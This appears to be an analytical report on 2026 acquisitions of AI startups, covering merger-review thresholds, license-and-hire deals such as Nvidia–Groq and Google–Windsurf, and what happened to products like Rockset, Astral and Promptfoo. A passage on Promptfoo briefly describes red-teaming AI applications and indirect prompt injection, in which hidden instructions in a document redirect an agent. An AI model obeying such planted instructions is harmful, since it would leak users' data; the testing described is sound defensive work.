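Before Amazon was linked to Decart, Anthropic was reportedly in talks in August to buy it for about $6 billion (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Anthropic was then a private AI startup, so whether the sale counted as one startup buying another could depend on which company bought Decart.

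By number of deals, PitchBook is almost certainly right. PitchBook-NVCA's figures for all American venture-backed companies imply that acquisitions were about two-thirds of exits in 2025, and many of the others were sales to investment funds. Most startups could never have listed. A company with five employees and no revenue can be sold but not listed on a major exchange, so its founders are choosing between a sale, another round and closing.

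The argument is much weaker when exits are measured by value. Fortune (2025) reported that AI accounted for a record 317 exits and 40% of exit value in 2025 up to early October, but that value included the listing of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. One listing can be worth more than many sales combined. If Anthropic lists at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, its listing will be worth as much as about 120 sales at $8 billion each.

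Very large startups are also hard to sell, because few companies can afford them. Garfinkle (2026), in *The cracks in venture are beginning to show*, reports from PitchBook data that unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion, are getting older but are still rarely sold or listed on a stock market. Stripe has stayed private for years and arranges for shareholders to sell some of their stock, but only large, sought-after companies can do this.

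### Rescued or fought over

The rise to 195 acquisitions could mean that more weak startups are giving up, or that more strong ones are attracting several bidders. OpenRouter and Cursor clearly belong to the second group. OpenRouter sold for about 50 times the total it had raised, three months after its last round, and Cursor reportedly had a $50 billion alternative. These are the best-documented AI sales of the year, but they may not be typical.

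Fierce bidding is probably not typical of the 195 acquisitions. The best evidence for it comes from companies outside the count, since Amazon and Nvidia are certainly not AI startups, and Stripe and SpaceX do not clearly qualify. Startups also tend to make smaller purchases than other buyers, although a small company can still be in demand.

A few of the acquisitions do look like sales of strong companies. Coefficient Bio's price was very high for a company of its size. Promptfoo sold eight months after raising $18.4 million, which a company with a modest payroll would not normally have spent by then. However, both buyers were among the richest startups in the world, and the many specialist buyers could not have paid such prices.

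The number of buyers rose by only 2% in the nine months, while repeat purchases increased. This is a little more evidence that failing startups aren't the whole explanation, since their low prices should have attracted many new buyers. Companies with plenty of money may have decided to buy more. The pattern would also appear if money were short everywhere else, because a struggling startup can only sell to a company that can pay.

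Sale prices would help settle the question. A startup that sells for less than it raised was probably in trouble, and one that sells for five times what it raised probably had a choice about selling. But most prices are secret. Carta may know more from its customers' records and could publish the share of sales in which investors got back less than they put in.

The number of bidders would be even more revealing, but private companies have no duty to publish it. Lessin's rumor of nine potential buyers became public only because OpenRouter was famous by then. In a small sale, founders may have spoken to 20 companies and received one offer, and they have good reason to mention the 20 conversations without saying that only one led to an offer.

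The time since each startup's last funding round is much easier to find. Databases usually record the dates of rounds even when they have no sale price, so Crunchbase could probably calculate this time for most of the 195 companies and compare it with 2025. Startups often raise enough money for about two years. If most of the additional sales in 2026 came about two years after the seller's last round, weak companies would be the better explanation, though some profitable startups also go years without raising money. If most came within a year of a round, few of the sellers can have been desperate for cash.

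## Merger review, and deals that fall outside it

One startup can usually buy another without telling any competition authority. Merger review is an authority's examination of an acquisition, before or after it closes, to stop deals that would weaken competition. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department share this work. The Clayton Act bans any purchase of a company's shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, whatever the price. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report larger deals in advance and wait before closing them.

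### What companies must report in the United States

Whether companies must report a deal depends on its value and, for mid-sized deals, on the size of the two companies. The limits below come from the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) and took effect on February 17, 2026. Some deals above them are exempt.

| Value of the deal | Do the companies have to report it? |
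|---|---|
| $133.9 million or less | No |
| More than $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Only if one company has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other has at least $26.8 million |
| More than $535.5 million | Yes, whatever the companies' size |

The first row covers most startups. Walker's median Series A valuation was $80 million, so a typical company at that stage could sell for $120 million without a filing. OpenAI's reported $100 million purchase of Torch was also too small to require one.

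The size test in the second row exempts some expensive deals. According to the FTC's *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2024), a company's size normally comes from its latest regular accounts, and a young startup's accounts may show few sales or assets. For example, if Coefficient Bio's sales and assets were both below $26.8 million, Anthropic did not have to report its $400 million purchase. A typical Series B company, valued at $191 million, is above the lower price limit but close to the size threshold, because the median round raises $25 million.

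When a deal needs a filing, both companies submit information about their businesses, and the buyer pays a fee of between $35,000 and $2.46 million. They then usually wait 30 days while one of the two agencies first reviews the deal. The agency can end the wait early, let it run out or send a "second request" for documents and data. If it sends one, the companies can't close until both have supplied the material and, typically, another 30 days have passed. After that, the FTC can drop the matter, negotiate changes or ask a court to block the deal. SpaceX closed its purchase of Cursor 59 days after signing, which would be very fast for a deal that received a second request.

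Companies reported 2,555 deals to the US antitrust agencies in the year to September 2026 (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). That figure covers every industry and is preliminary. It may be revised down, as the previous year's was, from 2,101 to 2,006. The agencies keep most filings confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 195 AI deals were reported. At least some probably were, since OpenAI said its purchases of Astral and Northslope needed regulatory approval.

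Colorado and Washington now require their own filings for certain deals, as Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) explains. Companies make these filings alongside the federal ones, so the state rules add paperwork to large deals but apply to few small ones.

### Deals too small to report

A deal that needs no filing can still be illegal. In 2012, Bazaarvoice, whose software handled product reviews for online shops, bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, for about $168 million without having to report it. The Justice Department sued after the deal closed and won in 2014. Bazaarvoice then had to sell PowerReviews, which it did for about $30 million.

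Such cases are rare because an agency first has to find out about the deal, then act after the buyer has moved the engineers, combined the products and perhaps closed one of them. Bazaarvoice still had a working business to sell, but if OpenAI had to reverse its purchase of NextSlide, whose team already works on ChatGPT, there might be little left to sell.

FTC Commissioner Mark Meador reminded companies in January 2026 that the agency could examine talent deals even without a filing, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026).

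### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In the United Kingdom, companies generally don't have to report a merger, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate one, usually within four months after the deal has closed and become public. Under rules in force since January 2025, it can do so if the company being bought has UK sales above £100 million, or if the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service. It can also review a deal if one company has at least a third of a market and more than £350 million in UK sales, even if the other has almost no revenue. That last test is well suited to very large companies buying startups, but it would not apply to a buyer like Endra.

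The European Commission's main test for merger review requires the companies to have combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them to each have more than €250 million in EU sales. An alternative test has lower thresholds but still requires substantial sales in several countries. A startup with €3 million in revenue falls below the thresholds in both tests, however highly regarded its model is.

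National governments can refer some smaller deals to the Commission. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that a country can't do this if its own law gives it no power to review the deal. Several countries, including Italy, let their authorities call in small deals for review. Italy used this power on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software divides work among AI chips, and referred the deal to the Commission, which approved it in December 2024.

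Such referrals remain unusual. In *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree*, written for SOMO, a Dutch group that studies corporate power, Çavuş counted 25 acquisitions by the largest technology companies in 2025. The companies sought the Commission's merger approval for only one, Google's purchase of Wiz. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires these companies, but few others, to report their other technology purchases, but reporting a deal does not give the Commission power to block it.

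### Many small purchases by one buyer

Merger review normally deals with one purchase at a time, which makes a series of small ones hard to assess. Authorities often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. In the United States, they presume a merger is harmful if it raises this total by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

Suppose a company with 20% of a market buys ten competitors, each with 1%. The first purchase adds 40 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the tenth adds 58, so each adds fewer than 100. Together, the ten purchases add 490 points and raise the buyer's share to 30%. If each competitor cost $20 million, the buyer would not have had to report any of these deals.

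The Merger Guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2023 address this problem. Under Guideline 8, the agencies may examine a whole series of acquisitions in the same or related lines of business, using the buyer's past deals and its plans as evidence of a strategy. The heads of both agencies kept the guidelines after the change of president in 2025. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson argued that the rules should be stable between administrations, according to the law firm Vedder Price. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) confirms that the guidelines still shaped reviews in 2026.

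But judges don't have to follow the guidelines, and the agencies need to know about the earlier purchases. The FTC introduced a longer filing form in February 2025, partly to get more detail on past acquisitions. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, and an appeals court refused to restore it while the FTC appealed, according to McDermott's *US M&A activity*. On the older form, buyers list only certain acquisitions from the previous five years in overlapping industries, and they can leave out companies with no more than $10 million in sales or assets, which include many acqui-hired startups.

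Repeat buying has become more common among AI startups, but OpenAI's purchases don't look much like the ten-competitor example. It bought a travel service, a camera software company and a talk show, which don't compete with one another, so adding up their market shares would be meaningless. Tomoro and Northslope do similar work, but so do the large consulting firms.

OpenAI's coding purchases raise a different concern, because Astral, Ona and Pierre supplied things that a coding agent needs more than they competed with Codex. Codex's competitors may need these products too, so OpenAI could in theory improve them for Codex first or make them less useful to everyone else. The risk is smaller for Astral's tools, which are open source, than for Ona's paid service, whose customers depend more on OpenAI's decisions.

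### How a license-and-hire deal works

In a license-and-hire deal, which lawyers also call a reverse acqui-hire, the buyer agrees to pay to license the startup's technology. The license is usually non-exclusive, so the startup still owns the technology and can license it to others. The buyer then offers jobs to the founders and the employees it wants. The startup may promise not to sue over the loss of its staff. It can pass some or all of the fee to its shareholders, and the company continues with the remaining staff.

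Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024 followed these steps. Microsoft paid $620 million for the license and $30 million for a promise not to sue, and Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, according to the think tank American Action Forum. Three months later, Amazon made a similar deal with the AI startup Adept and hired its founders and about two-thirds of its staff.

The legal advantage comes from the wording of the reporting law, which applies when a company acquires another's "voting securities or assets" (Applied Antitrust, *Hart-Scott-Rodino Act*). An exclusive license can count as an asset because it leaves the startup unable to use or sell the technology. A non-exclusive license normally doesn't count, and neither do employees, because a company doesn't own them. A buyer can therefore spend billions on a non-exclusive license and a startup's staff without filing, whereas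 it would have to report any outright purchase above $535.5 million.

Under an FTC rule, if companies use an arrangement to avoid filing, the agencies may disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The rule depends on the companies' purpose, so an internal email about escaping review could be valuable evidence.

Avoiding review cannot explain every license-and-hire deal. Anthropic hired Humanloop's founders and OpenAI hired Convogo's team, but buying either startup outright would probably have been too small a deal to report. Hiring a team is also quicker than buying a company, and the hiring company does not take on the startup's debts, customer contracts or possible lawsuits.

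A count of acquisitions can be misleading even if it correctly excludes these deals. If more buyers switched to licensing and hiring, the count could fall even though just as many startups lost their founders.

### Windsurf

Windsurf made an AI coding tool that competed with Cursor. In April 2025, OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion, according to Çavuş. The talks reportedly failed because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft access to technology that OpenAI acquired, and Microsoft would not make an exception.

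In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other important staff and took a non-exclusive license to its technology, reportedly for $2.4 billion. Three days later, Cognition, the startup behind the coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf. The price was an estimated $250 million.

A 2025 count of AI startups buying other AI startups would include Cognition's purchase of Windsurf but not Google's deal, because Google is a listed company and did not buy Windsurf. The count would therefore include about 9% of the $2.65 billion that the two companies reportedly paid. If OpenAI had completed its purchase, the count would still have shown one acquisition, but its value would have been $3 billion.

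Çavuş asks why Google would pay nearly ten times as much for part of Windsurf as Cognition paid for control of what remained. Avoiding review may be part of the answer, but the buyers also got different things. Google got the founders and researchers while Windsurf was still intact, whereas Cognition got the product, the customers and most of the employees just after the founders and researchers had left. The price difference suggests that Google valued a few people very highly.

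### Groq

Groq designed chips for running trained AI models, a market in which Nvidia was far larger. On December 24, 2025, the two companies announced that Nvidia would license Groq's technology and hire some of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Groq was to remain independent under a new chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). The companies did not submit the deal for competition review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*.

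News reports and senators put the price at $20 billion. Nvidia's own accounts show that it paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). The $20 billion figure may include pay for the people Nvidia hired.

Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of the price as goodwill and $2.5 billion as technology. American accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business while publicly describing it as a license. This makes it harder to argue that the deal was an ordinary license, though it does not prove that Nvidia broke competition law, which has its own definitions.

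The Justice Department began investigating soon after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The department wants to know whether Nvidia structured the deal as a license to avoid review. Nvidia defended the result, saying that Groq's story showed the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers, but this does not explain why it chose a license.

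The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* predicts that the case will be difficult, because competition law generally looks for a change of control and a non-exclusive license doesn't transfer control. That may overstate the difficulty, since the Clayton Act covers the purchase of "any part of the assets" of another company. The government could argue that Nvidia acquired important assets without controlling Groq, but it would still have to show that a team and a license count as assets and that the deal harmed competition.

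Groq has been trying to raise $650 million to rebuild, so it may become a serious competitor again. The Next Web considers fines more likely than an order to undo the deal, even if the government wins. Such an order could not force Ross and the other engineers to return to Groq. Nvidia also hired 109 people from Poolside in a similar deal, which could make it harder to present the Groq license as an isolated decision.

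### What the authorities have done

American officials repeatedly criticized license-and-hire deals in early 2026. On January 16, Ferguson said that the FTC was beginning to check whether they were "an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) reports that Meador worried companies might hire people mainly to keep them from competitors. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called the deals a "red flag".

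Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, urged the agencies in February to scrutinize the deals and block or reverse those that broke the law. In March, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) asked Nvidia's chief executive in a letter for details of the Groq agreement, which they said seemed designed to evade regulators.

On March 25, the two agencies asked the public which kinds of deals companies should have to report, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The next day, the FTC's top antitrust official said that license-and-hire deals appeared to have no purpose except to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). The small deals by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this claim is too broad. A new reporting rule would probably do more than further warnings, because it would tell companies in advance which deals to file. But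 it would have to distinguish license-and-hire deals from ordinary software licensing and recruitment of engineers.

The CMA had already reviewed one such deal, Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection. In September 2024, it decided that the arrangement counted as a merger under British law, but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter much. The CMA has also warned that companies may have arranged some AI partnerships and investments to avoid merger rules, as Çavuş notes. But in March 2025, it closed its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI after finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

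The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger in 2024, but it could not review the deal because the countries that had referred it withdrew their requests after the court ruling that September. The Next Web points out that neither a license nor a round of hiring is by itself a merger under EU law, though the Commission's position on Inflection shows that the two together can be. The Commission's main difficulty is getting the power to review deals involving startups with few European sales. According to Torys, it is now encouraging national authorities to refer license-and-hire deals that fall below the usual limits. It also planned to finish new merger guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

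### The dispute over stricter review

SOMO and other critics argue that the largest companies are absorbing future competitors before anyone can examine the deals. They worry most when a market leader buys or hollows out a promising challenger. Nvidia's deal with Groq is a strong example. Critics also object when buyers close a competitor's product, although a closure alone is poor evidence because many startups would have failed anyway.

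The main argument against stricter review is that it would discourage people from starting companies. Most exits are sales, so investors who expect regulators to block sales may put in less money, and would-be founders may take safe jobs instead. Even a review that ends in approval can hurt a startup with four months of cash left. Its engineers may accept other jobs while they wait, and its customers may stop signing contracts.

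This argument is strongest when a startup has only one possible buyer. OpenRouter reportedly had several, so an authority could have ruled out one of them without costing its investors much. A small company whose only offer comes from the market leader might shut down if the sale were blocked. Investors consider both cases when deciding what to fund, but they would lose far less from a rule aimed at market leaders than from one that slowed every sale.

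Stricter rules on license-and-hire deals could also harm employees. An engineer at Groq should be free to work for Nvidia, and a rule that treated every group hire as a merger would make changing jobs harder. The FTC has opposed contracts that stop workers from joining competitors. The case for review is much stronger when a buyer pays the old employer billions of dollars in the same deal.

Purchases by startups can make markets more competitive. If Cognition had not bought Windsurf, the remaining staff would have had to compete with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without their founders. Cognition gave them a coding agent and gained an established product and its customers. Buying Daily may similarly help Deepgram compete with larger companies that already own every part of a voice system.

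But a startup that buys others can itself be a market leader. ChatGPT is the best-known general-purpose chatbot, so if OpenAI bought the developer of another one, the deal would deserve the same scrutiny as one by Google, even though a database would list it as one startup buying another.

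## What becomes of the products, staff and customers

After a sale, a startup's product usually shuts down, becomes part of the buyer's product or continues under its existing name. These outcomes can overlap, because a buyer can close a service to customers and still use its code.

Closing a small product often makes sense for the buyer. Suppose a startup has $2 million a year in sales and needs six of its twelve engineers to keep its service running. A buyer like OpenAI would hardly notice the $2 million and would probably rather have all twelve engineers working on ChatGPT. Closing a popular open-source tool makes less sense, because much of its value to the buyer comes from the number of people who use it.

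### Rockset, Context.ai and Hiro

The database company Rockset (2024) announced on June 21, 2024, that OpenAI had bought it. It told customers to expect "no immediate change" but said it would gradually move them off the service. According to Rockset's *Announcement FAQs*, customers who paid by the month had a little over three months, until September 30, to leave. Those with longer contracts were to agree on individual plans with Rockset. It accepted no new accounts, and people on free trials could not become paying customers.

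Three months is a short time to replace a database. A customer has to choose a new one, copy its data over, rewrite the parts of its software that depended on Rockset and check that everything still works. The analyst Sanjeev Mohan said in TechTarget's *Rockset acquisition strengthens OpenAI's enterprise play* that "Rockset customers are finished." OpenAI planned to keep Rockset's technology and use it for retrieval, which means finding relevant information for a model to use in its answer.

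Context.ai, which had raised $3.5 million, was much smaller. Its dashboard let companies analyze their AI models' output and performance, according to Mezha's *OpenAI brings in Context.ai startup team to improve evaluation*. Maginative's *OpenAI Acqui-hires Context.ai Team to Boost Model Evaluation Efforts* reported that in April 2025 the two founders agreed to wind down the company's products and join OpenAI to work on evaluations, or tests of AI models.

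Hiro's users had the least time. The personal finance app, which claimed to have helped clients manage more than $1 billion in assets, announced its sale in April 2026 and set April 20 as its last day, according to Banking Dive. Even if it had made the announcement on April 1, users would have had less than three weeks. They could export their data until May 13. (The April date also means that Hiro was not among OpenAI's first six purchases of the year, so OpenAI made at least 13 in the period that Crunchbase News counted.)

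In May, OpenAI added personal finance tools to ChatGPT. It said Hiro's expertise had contributed to them, but work on the tools had begun before the purchase, according to Quartz (2026). A former Hiro user could get something similar from ChatGPT within about a month, but would have to set it up again and trust OpenAI with the same bank accounts.

### Astral and Promptfoo

OpenAI made stronger promises about the two open-source companies. Astral told users in March 2026 that OpenAI would continue supporting Astral's Python tools after the deal closed, and that the team would keep developing them in public. OpenAI wrote, slightly less firmly, that it "plans to support" them.

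Programmers download Astral's tools hundreds of millions of times a month, so many of them had reason to worry. The developer Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, called the tools "increasingly load-bearing" for Python. In a discussion of his post under the same title on the Python community's forum, one participant offered to help pay for a fork, a separate version that other people develop from the same code. Another programmer, in the thread *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, was calmer, arguing that many important open-source projects would shut down if one exhausted volunteer quit, and that a company that pays for such work does some good even if it eventually stops.

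Astral was a venture-funded company that gave away its main products, so its users already depended on investors' willingness to keep funding it. They now depend on OpenAI's interest in Python, which should last as long as Codex has to write and run Python code.

Promptfoo was about two years old when OpenAI bought it. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, reported that more than 350,000 developers had used it, that 130,000 used it each month, and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. The company had 23 employees. Its founders promised to keep the tool open source and to continue supporting models from many developers and serving existing customers.

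Promptfoo was still available in late 2026. On June 3, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Evals became read-only on October 31, and OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for November 30.

OpenAI closed its own product, Evals, and kept the one it had bought. Evals customers had almost six months to move, about twice as long as Rockset's monthly customers. OpenAI instructs them to rebuild each test by hand and check the results, because the two systems may score the same answer differently.

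### A testing tool owned by one of the companies it tests

Promptfoo's work includes red teaming, attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Its tool writes hostile requests, sends them to an AI application and grades the replies. A request might be designed to make a bank's chatbot reveal another customer's balance. Developers can compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others by running the same tests on each.

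Suppose the bank does this and finds that 4% of the attacks succeed against OpenAI's model and 3% against Anthropic's. The bank may choose Anthropic, and OpenAI would then lose a customer because of its own tool. OpenAI therefore has a conflict of interest, because it is supposed to keep the test fair but profits if its own models do well.

OpenAI's ownership of the tool could matter even if nobody falsifies a result. Whoever maintains the tool decides which attacks to add first, what counts as a failure, which model grades by default, and how soon the tool supports a competitor's new model. An OpenAI engineer could make these decisions honestly and still know OpenAI's models and their weaknesses best.

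TinyFish, a startup that builds web agents, compares the purchase of Promptfoo in its newsletter to auditing before the Enron scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other work than for the audit, which gave Andersen a reason not to upset Enron. TinyFish also cites the credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies that issued the debt they rated. Both comparisons are useful but somewhat harsh on Promptfoo. Outsiders could not redo Enron's audit, but a developer who distrusts a Promptfoo result can read much of the code, change the grader and run the test again.

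TinyFish also argues in the deal's favor that most teams skip red teaming because it takes a separate tool and extra effort. If OpenAI builds the tests into Frontier, its platform for business agents, more companies will run them. A test by an interested party is better than no test, at least for a company that has already chosen OpenAI's models, but it is less help to a company that is still choosing.

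The founders' main assurance was that Promptfoo would keep supporting other developers' models, and so far it has. In April, Promptfoo advertised side-by-side comparisons of models from competing companies and listed Anthropic as a user. In late October 2026, its *Data Handling and Privacy* used one of Anthropic's Claude models to show how to choose a different grader.

But a user with an OpenAI key who keeps the default settings gets tests written and graded through OpenAI. This is weak evidence of favoritism, because the default grader already ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 at the time of the sale, according to TinyFish. TinyFish's more serious complaint was that OpenAI had announced no formal separation between the people who run the open-source project and those who build its paid products. Such a separation could give outside developers a vote on which tests to include.

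Confidentiality is a further problem. If users have no OpenAI key or login and choose no other provider, Promptfoo's own servers write the red-team tests and grade the replies. Those servers receive a description of the application, the prompts, the replies and the user's email address. This information went to a small independent company before March 2026 and now goes to a subsidiary of OpenAI. A competing model developer may not want to reveal the weaknesses of an unreleased product to a rival's subsidiary.

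### What an open-source license protects

Promptfoo's code is under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell it if they keep the license notice. OpenAI can't in practice revoke the license for versions already released. If OpenAI neglected the project, other programmers could legally start a fork.

The license covers Promptfoo's code, though, and users also depend on its servers. Some tests run only there, including those for harmful content, bias, medical advice and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. A fork would have the program that requests these tests but not the service that creates them.

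| What users rely on | What they would have if OpenAI abandoned the project |
|---|---|
| Versions already released | Everything, permanently |
| Tests for new kinds of attack | Only what other programmers wrote |
| Tests that run on Promptfoo's servers | Nothing, until someone rebuilt them |
| The name and the official download pages | Nothing, since OpenAI would keep control of them |
| The 23 people who built the company | Their past work, but not their time |

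Large companies can pay for a version that runs every test inside their own network. This solves the confidentiality problem, but these customers rely on a contract with OpenAI rather than the MIT license.

A fork also needs contributors and users. TinyFish counted 248 contributors to Promptfoo and argued that copying the code is far easier than persuading them, and the large companies that use it, to move. This is probably right, although a fork would not need all 248, because a few people do most of the work in most open-source projects. The bigger obstacle is that many of Promptfoo's main contributors now work for OpenAI.

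The most likely danger is that the free tool gradually falls behind the paid service, rather than that OpenAI abandons it. According to OpenAI's *Red teaming*, the company now sells a managed testing service to large businesses and points everyone else to the free tool. OpenAI could keep its promise to maintain the free version and still give its best new tests to paying customers first. Promptfoo also sold a paid version before the purchase, so it already had a reason to do the same. But as an independent company it needed the free tool to attract customers, while OpenAI has many other ways to find them.

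Just before its sale, Promptfoo released ModelAudit, a scanner that looks for dangerous code hidden in AI model files, as open source in early March 2026, according to Sacra.

### How long acquired staff stay

A buyer that closes the product has little left if the team then leaves. The best evidence on how often acquired workers leave comes from *Predictable Exodus* (2020), by J. Daniel Kim of the Wharton School. The paper used US Census Bureau records linking workers to employers to compare people who joined a company when it bought their high-tech startup with people whom the buyers hired in the ordinary way. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires.

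At those rates, a buyer that acquired a team of twelve would lose four within a year, compared with one or two if it had hired twelve people individually.

Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, mostly do not choose their new employer. Someone who joined a ten-person startup to avoid working for a big company may end up at one anyway. Kim tested this by estimating each worker's preference for startups from the choices of similar workers. Those with the strongest preference were the most likely to leave. Acquired workers who left were also more likely to start their own companies, some of which competed with the buyer.

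Kim studied acquisitions from before the current AI boom, and there are reasons to expect lower departure rates in an AI acqui-hire. The buyer picks the people it wants, each of them accepts an offer, and retention pay rewards them for staying. Kim's sample also includes purchases made for a product, which often leave the buyer with a second finance department it doesn't need. Census records don't show whether a worker resigned or lost the job, so some of the 33% who left were probably laid off.

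Other things could make the AI rates higher. An engineer with experience at a leading AI company can easily raise money for a new startup or get a large offer from a competitor. Retention pay may also postpone departures until the last payment instead of preventing them, and a first-year figure would leave out those later departures.

A workforce can shrink quickly when the buyer mainly wants the product, as Windsurf's did. In August 2025, about three weeks after Cognition bought what remained of the company, The Information reported that Cognition had laid off 30 Windsurf employees and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so. The layoffs alone removed about 13% of the staff, while a smaller share of the ordinary hires in Kim's study left within a year. Windsurf is an extreme case because Google had just hired its leaders.

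No one can yet calculate what share of staff leave within a year of the 195 acquisitions of 2026, because the earliest deals will not reach their first anniversary until January 2027. Researchers could eventually estimate it from the job histories that people post on LinkedIn.

### Killer acquisitions

In a killer acquisition, a company buys a potential competitor to shut down its product. Economists took the idea much more seriously after Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma published *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), a study of the drug industry. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects at over 4,000 companies and checked whether development continued after a sale.

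Most experimental drugs fail, so a project that stops after a sale proves nothing by itself. The economists therefore compared acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own work with those that didn't. A project overlapped if the buyer already had, or was developing, a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. Buyers were less likely to continue the overlapping projects. The difference was largest where the buyer faced little competition or had many years left on its patent, and so had the most to lose from a new drug.

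The size of the difference gives an estimate of how many projects the buyers killed. Suppose 20% of the projects without overlap continue, but only 15% of those with overlap. If nothing else distinguishes the groups, buyers must have killed a quarter of the overlapping projects. If a quarter of all acquisitions involve overlap, about 6% of the total are killer acquisitions. The study's actual estimate was 5.3% to 7.4%. These deals were also unusually common just below the price at which companies had to report them to the authorities.

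There is little reason to trust the estimate of about 12 killer acquisitions that comes from applying 6% to the 195 AI deals. A patent can stop anyone else from making a drug that a buyer has shelved, and a replacement takes years of trials. Software such as NextSlide's is much quicker to copy, so buying one startup just to close it is rarely worth the price.

Closing a product is also weaker evidence of a killer acquisition in software than in the drug industry. A drug company that drops a project usually stops work on it, but a software company can close an app and put its team to work on the same problem. In *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch examined 175 acquisitions that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made from 2015 to 2017. They found that the buyers discontinued most of the products, but that only one deal might have been a killer acquisition.

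Of the five OpenAI purchases described here, Hiro comes closest to the pattern, because OpenAI was reportedly already working on finance tools when it bought the app and closed it. But OpenAI also hired Hiro's whole team and credited its expertise, and there are many other finance apps. Promptfoo overlapped with OpenAI's own Evals, but OpenAI closed Evals rather than Promptfoo.

The drug study is more relevant where a startup would be hard to replace. It is more likely to apply to Nvidia's deal with Groq than to most software purchases, because a new chip takes years and a lot of money to develop. But Nvidia wanted to use Groq's technology, so the deal may have weakened a competitor without ending any product.

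### When a supplier stops being neutral

Customers can lose features even when a product stays available. Cursor let programmers choose between models from several developers, although it was also training its own. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the company. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) proposed November 12 as the cutoff date and said that Cursor would not get any new OpenAI models before then.

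OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason, which it did not mention. Cursor competes with Codex, and programmers who want OpenAI's models now have more reason to switch to Codex. But OpenAI had supplied Cursor before the sale, when the two products already competed, so the new owner probably did make the difference. Programmers who preferred using Cursor with an OpenAI model lost that combination because of the deal. They may gain from better Cursor models, now that the company can use SpaceX's chips.

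OpenRouter's customers run less risk of this kind, because Stripe has no models of its own. Promptfoo is in between. It can test a competitor's model through the same paid connection that any customer uses, so Anthropic would find it hard to cut off Promptfoo without cutting off its own customers. Anthropic's engineers can also keep using the free tool, which OpenAI pays to maintain, but they can no longer treat the company behind it as neutral.

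Competitors of the acquired company can use the uncertainty to win its customers. After the Rockset deal, the database company SingleStore told Rockset's customers in *Migrate From Rockset* that it would commit by contract never to make them leave if someone bought SingleStore. This was a sales pitch, but the offer was useful because a buyer that acquires a whole company normally takes on its contracts, while a promise in an announcement is much harder to enforce.
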